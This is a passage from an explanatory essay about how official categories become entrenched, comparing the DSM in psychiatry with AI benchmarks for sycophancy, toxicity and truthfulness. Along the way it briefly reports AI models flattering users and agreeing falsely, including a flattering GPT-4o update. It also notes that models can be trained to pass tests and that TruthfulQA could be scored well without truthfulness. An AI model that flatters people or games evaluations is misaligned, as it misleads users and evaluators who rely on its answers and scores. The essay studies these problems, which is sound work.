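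The later research that they cite in a revised version of the paper mostly supports the same conclusion. Meryl Ye and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026 and found that researchers had split sycophancy into a range of constructs, often with different definitions. Vennemeyer is also an author of that survey, so it isn't fully independent. Jain, Park and colleagues found that long conversations affect agreement with users and mirroring of their perspective differently. However, these findings concern definitions and behaviour, and several behaviours under one label could still share a mechanism.

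Even if the mechanisms are separate, the behaviours may have a common origin. Flu causes both a cough and a fever, though a medicine can treat one without affecting the other. Flattery and false agreement might similarly both come from training that rewards a model for pleasing people. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers intervened on finished models and did not vary the training. It does show that a developer who reduces one behaviour can't assume the other will go away.

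### What a label can do on its own

A label can be useful without a theory behind it. Users can use it to complain about a chatbot in one word, developers can use it to count how often a behaviour occurs and notice that a new version is worse, and companies can coordinate around it without agreeing on a mechanism.

A label can't explain the behaviour it names. Pérez-Álvarez (2017), in *The Four Causes of ADHD*, accuses psychiatrists of circular reasoning about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On his account, they say that a child fidgets because he has ADHD, and that they know he has ADHD because he fidgets. Pérez-Álvarez is a committed critic of the diagnosis, and his opponents would say that genetics and neuroscience provide independent evidence for it. He disputes that evidence, but both sides can agree that the explanation needs evidence other than the symptoms. Saying that a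 model praised a bad essay because the model is sycophantic is also circular if the praise is the only evidence of sycophancy.

A label also doesn't let us predict what a model will do in a new kind of case. Suppose a model gets a poor sycophancy score in conversations about sums and essays, and is then used to manage people's savings. If a customer is excited about a foolish investment, whether the model will object depends on what produced the score, which the label doesn't identify.

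A theory about training could help settle whether flattery and false agreement belong under one word. OpenAI blamed its flattering GPT-4o update on the weight it had given to users' immediate ratings. That is one company's account of one incident, but it implies that sycophancy should be worst on subjects where people enjoy agreement and rate the answer on the spot, and that it should fall when the developer gives those ratings less weight. A developer could test this by training several copies of a model that differ only in that weight, then measuring flattery and false agreement separately. If both rose with the weight, the two behaviours would have a common cause in training, which would be a reason to keep one word for them despite their separate mechanisms. If only flattery rose, two words would probably be better.

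## What listing does to agreement afterwards

AI researchers don't agree on a definition of sycophancy today. Suppose a survey in 2030 finds that nearly all of them define it the same way, but that most learned the word from a benchmark released in 2027. The survey would mainly show that they had read the benchmark, which might have used that definition because it was the easiest of half a dozen to score.

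A listing can therefore produce the agreement that people later cite to defend it, so the sixth check is whether the agreement came first. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers already shared a definition when a property was listed. A survey just before the listing would find strong agreement nine times in ten if they did, and one time in ten if they didn't. Finding strong agreement would raise the 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%. Ten years later, courses and papers have spread the official definition, so a survey would find strong agreement eight times in ten even if researchers hadn't shared a definition at the start, and still nine times in ten if they had. The same finding would then raise the 30% to only 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) ≈ 33%.

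It helps to look for people the list could not have influenced. The psychiatric textbooks that Kendler reviewed all date from before 1957, so the 1980 criteria can't have influenced them. The textbooks describe many of the same symptoms, which is decent evidence that psychiatrists already shared much of the idea.

### How a category comes to seem settled

*Reification* means treating a category as a real entity because it has a name and an official definition. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky argued that "the mere fact that a diagnostic concept is listed" in an official manual, with a precise definition, encourages people to reify it. This can happen even when the manual contains a disclaimer, as the fourth edition of the DSM did.

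The threshold for major depression shows how listing a condition can affect later agreement about it. Spitzer said that his group required five symptoms because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", according to the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026). Some threshold was needed, and five was a reasonable guess. But researchers who then wanted grants to study depression had good reason to recruit patients with at least five symptoms, because funders and other researchers were using the same definition. Kirmayer and Crafa write in *What kind of science for psychiatry?* (2014) that most studies funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health and similar bodies compared groups defined by the DSM. They add that as findings about these groups accumulated, the categories came to look more solid and natural, and new ones became harder to develop.

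Measurement and teaching tend to follow funding. In *DSM Issues* (2014), Kendler complains that research interviews cover only the DSM's criteria, that large population surveys typically do the same, and that trainee psychiatrists learn to concentrate on them. Treatment guidelines use the same categories. When the next committee reviews the literature, it will find thousands of papers on depression defined as five or more of the nine symptoms, and far fewer on any alternative definition. This can happen even if nobody believes that the threshold marks a natural boundary.

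Even with 50,000 respondents, a survey that covers only the nine official symptoms of depression can't show whether slowed speech, which most of the old textbooks mention, would have been a better sign than one of those nine.

Steven Hyman, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health before Insel, makes the strongest version of this complaint in *The diagnosis of mental disorders* (2010). He argues that the DSM's criteria dominate thinking in clinical practice, research, drug development and law. In his view, a system psychiatrists created to give themselves a shared language has also given them "epistemic blinders". He doubts that they can reach valid diagnoses by refining the criteria for existing disorders or adding new ones.

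We can't know what psychiatrists would have discovered without the DSM, so it is hard to say how much its categories have kept them from seeing. Some research has clearly looked beyond those categories. Insel's Research Domain Criteria cut across them, and so does the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, which starts from statistical patterns in people's symptoms.

A category can also change the people it describes. Lars Veldmeijer sought help for stress and anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic and received a diagnosis of autism. In Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, he recalls being delighted at first. He then began to avoid teaching, unplanned visitors and busy cities, which he hadn't done before, and he became more anxious. After about half a year, he presumably matched the description of autism better than when he first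 sought help. He eventually had the diagnosis removed from his records. One case can't show how often this happens, although his co-author, the psychiatrist Jim van Os, has met many patients with similar stories.

AI developers change their models in response to tests much more directly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. It reports the argument that benchmarks help shape what they measure, because they influence how developers train and apply their models. Suppose a popular sycophancy test is mostly about essays, and every large developer trains its models to stop praising bad ones. How much a model praises bad essays will then depend on how much of this training it received. A later study might find a clear, measurable trait that hardly existed before the test.

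### A definition that spread

Toxicity in AI has been through most of these steps. A Google unit built Perspective, an automated scorer, to help websites moderate comments. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. RealToxicityPrompts used the scorer in 2020, and HELM then used RealToxicityPrompts. A definition written for comment sections thus became the usual working definition of toxicity for language models.

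Defining toxicity as rudeness is sensible for the definition's original purpose, but a model can do harm without being rude. A polite argument for taking the vote away from an ethnic group might get a much lower toxicity score than a friendly insult in a short story.

The definition can also change without the researchers who rely on it choosing to change it. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the models' answers from HELM with a newer version of Perspective, and the ranking of the models changed.

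### What courts and regulators do with a listing

A category becomes harder to change once officials rely on it. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* (Rix, 2026) describes how courts and tribunals in the British Isles use the two manuals. A reviewer of the article recalled that legal reports seldom mentioned the manuals in the 1980s, that mentioning them was optional from about 1990, and that it has been almost obligatory since about 2005.

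Angela Rorrison, who ran the first-aid room at a Scottish college, sued over a manager's treatment of her, which she said had caused severe anxiety, panic attacks and depression. A court dismissed her case in 1999 because nothing suggested that a psychiatrist had diagnosed her condition or recognised it as a disorder, and her lawyers hadn't named a disorder from the DSM. In 2005 an immigration judge took an expert's failure to apply either manual as a sign of a lack of rigour. A guide for lawyers now warns that claimants whose condition fits neither manual will probably struggle to win compensation, which gives experts who read it a reason to find a diagnosis that fits.

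Other courts have been more flexible. In another 2005 case, an expert argued that doctors should not treat Mr B, a detained patient, without his consent, because Mr B had never met the manuals' criteria for mania or hypomania, which require symptoms to last at least seven days and four days respectively. The court accepted that four days was an arbitrary minimum and refused to let a rigid reading of the criteria settle a legal question. In 2022 a Scottish court found that a man had suffered psychiatric injury from sexual abuse at school, even though his condition at the time fell outside the DSM.

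The DSM warns that a diagnosis usually doesn't establish that somebody meets a legal standard, but Rix finds that few courts seem to know this. He also argues that calling the manuals' consensus scientific is misleading, because scientific consensus emerges across a whole community and a committee can at best summarise it. That may be slightly too strong, since a committee's summary can be accurate, though we would need evidence from outside the committee to know whether it was.

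Judges have good reason to want a public list of illnesses like the DSM, because without one each side could hire an expert with a private definition of illness. That reason holds whether or not psychiatrists agree about what is in the DSM, so its popularity in court is not evidence that they agree.

Insurers may also react when an entry is removed. DSM-5 dropped Rett syndrome, which earlier editions had placed with autism, after researchers found its genetic basis. Some American insurers then stopped covering treatment for its psychiatric symptoms, so patients lost money even though the entry was removed because scientists understood the condition better. The committee planning the next DSM recounts this in extracts from its main paper that a member of a health forum posted (Andy (2026), in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*). Committees that remember this may be slower to remove another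 entry.

The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks an official role. A company that offers a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", and one ground for finding such risk is that the model has "high-impact capabilities". Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will be fundamental to assessing these capabilities, but the Act also presumes them in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the Act, benchmarks are also meant to inform the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

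The Act doesn't say which benchmarks to use. An annex mentions evaluations of a model's "level of autonomy", but a regulator who asked for an autonomy score could receive a measure of any of the three abilities OpenAI once listed under that name. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's own research centre, warn policymakers against placing disproportionate trust in benchmarks.

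### How thermometers got better

Scientists have sometimes reached real agreement by starting with a poor standard and improving it, so people don't always need to understand a property before they put it on a list. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes the best-known example in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Water doesn't always boil at quite the same temperature, which was a problem for thermometer makers who wanted to use boiling water as a fixed point for their scales. An English thermometer from the 1750s has one mark for where water begins to boil and a higher one for where it boils vehemently. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, because the steam's temperature was much steadier.

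Choosing the fluid was harder. Thermometer makers divided the distance between the freezing and boiling marks into equal degrees, which assumes that the fluid expands evenly. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at both marks gave different readings in between. Finding out which was right required knowing the true temperature, which could only be measured with a thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way round this. He reasoned that an object can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because those made with different kinds of glass could differ by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he used air as his standard.

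Regnault's test could show that a type of thermometer was unreliable, but not that any type was correct, because all the air thermometers might have shared an error, and in fact they shared a small one. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then used experiments on expanding gases to estimate how far air thermometers departed from that definition. Physicists were now correcting thermometers with a theory they had relied on thermometers to develop, a process Chang calls *epistemic iteration*.

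It worked partly because physicists had several instruments that went wrong in different ways. They also had comparisons that an instrument could fail, and they were willing to demote a popular instrument when it failed.

### Whether psychiatry and AI evaluation can do the same

Psychiatrists have few independent instruments. Many of their interviews and questionnaires ask about the same official criteria, so they can agree with one another even if the criteria are wrong. One exception is narcolepsy, a sleep disorder whose DSM-5 criteria include low levels of a particular chemical in the spinal fluid. But the group reviewing biological tests for the next DSM concedes that, apart from recent tests for Alzheimer's disease, none has been accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis.

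Psychiatrists do run tests that a diagnosis can fail, such as the field trials for DSM-5. The American Psychiatric Association kept major depression despite its low kappa, a measure of agreement between clinicians, but it dropped a listed measure called the Global Assessment of Functioning, which was meant to score how well a patient coped with daily life. A patient could get the same score for serious symptoms as for serious impairment, so the score didn't reliably measure functioning. DSM-5 recommended a World Health Organization questionnaire instead, but put it in a section that many readers took to be optional.

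Kendler has applied Chang's idea to psychiatry and favours gradual improvement, but he sees a limit he calls the "box canyon problem". Small corrections work if the current criteria are roughly right, but if they are badly wrong, psychiatrists may be like hikers in a canyon with a single entrance, who can't get out by walking further. He thinks supporters of a radically different system should have to show that it does better on the evidence before it replaces the DSM. That seems fair, but his own complaint about the surveys suggests that the comparison would favour the DSM, because so much of the existing data covers only the symptoms it lists.

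AI researchers are better placed than psychiatrists to meet the first two conditions. They can compare human raters, model judges and a model's internal states, although model judges often share errors. They can also run comparisons that psychiatrists can't, because no group of patients would take as many tests as Desai and colleagues gave their models. Desai and colleagues compared tests with the same label, in a check that resembles Regnault's, and the refusal and bias tests often failed it.

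Researchers sometimes revise a test that fails. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021, asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. HELM included it, and many developers reported scores on its multiple-choice version as a measure of truthfulness. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick out the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. A model could therefore score well without knowing or telling the truth. TruthfulQA's makers responded with a new multiple-choice version and recommended it over the old ones. They also reported that most models did about equally well on the old and new versions, so few models seem to have been exploiting the flaw.

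That correction was quick, partly because nobody's insurance depended on the old version. But AI developers can train a model until it passes a test. Regnault didn't have this problem, because a thermometer doesn't change the boiling point of water. And a company that has reported scores on the same test for five models in a row has a reason to use it for the sixth, even if a better test exists, because otherwise readers can't see the trend.

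### The plan for the next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the manual's future, by the committee that is planning it. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), an assessment would have four parts:

- the patient's circumstances, including income, culture, daily functioning and quality of life
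- biological factors, such as genetic results or brain scans
- diagnoses, which could be broad or specific
- symptoms that occur across many conditions, such as anxiety

A doctor who had just met a patient could record "psychosis" and wait for more information before choosing a particular disorder. The manual would be online and would probably be updated every year, and "Statistical" in its title would become "Scientific". The association presented the new name as a suggestion, but by May, Psychiatric News (2026) was reporting it as settled. The manual has no publication date.

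The committee accepts several old criticisms. KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that its chair, Maria Oquendo, said perhaps the most salient was that the DSM doesn't address causes. The committee also accepts that the disorders are not natural kinds. In the extracts that Andy posted, it worries that doctors, patients and the public treat them as natural kinds, and hopes that recording symptoms that cross diagnostic boundaries will make this less likely. It says the complaint that the DSM puts reliability before validity is a valid concern, but that nobody has a solution ready to adopt.

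The new position on causes is less of a change than it sounds. The committee is considering a statement that biology and environment interact to produce mental disorders. A Freudian and a brain researcher could both agree with this, because it rules out very little. The committee also admits that scientists don't yet understand how the interaction works.

The experts consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026) mostly welcomed the plan. One of them, Eduard Vieta, advised on DSM-5 and recognises many of the changes from proposals made in 2007 and 2008 that DSM-5 left out or adopted only in part. If he is right, some of these changes will have taken about twenty years.

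Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo are much more hostile in Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026). They argue that the plan ignores validity, as its predecessors did. By their count, researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses and DSM-III listed 292, so the other 278 were invalid. This goes too fast, because a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be sound. But their count does show how little a place in the manual required. One of their proposals is to rank the diagnoses by the strength of the evidence, and another is to abolish the DSM and rely on textbooks and research. (Ghaemi works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.)

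Veldmeijer and van Os object that the plan doesn't address how a diagnosis can change the person who receives it. Aftab, who likes much of the redesign, thinks the lack of a separate place for psychological factors such as personality traits is inexcusable. He also wants the manual to explain its thresholds and show how well researchers have validated each diagnosis, for example with figures on agreement between clinicians. Readers have to look up the field trials to learn that clinicians agreed far more often about PTSD than about disruptive mood dysregulation disorder.
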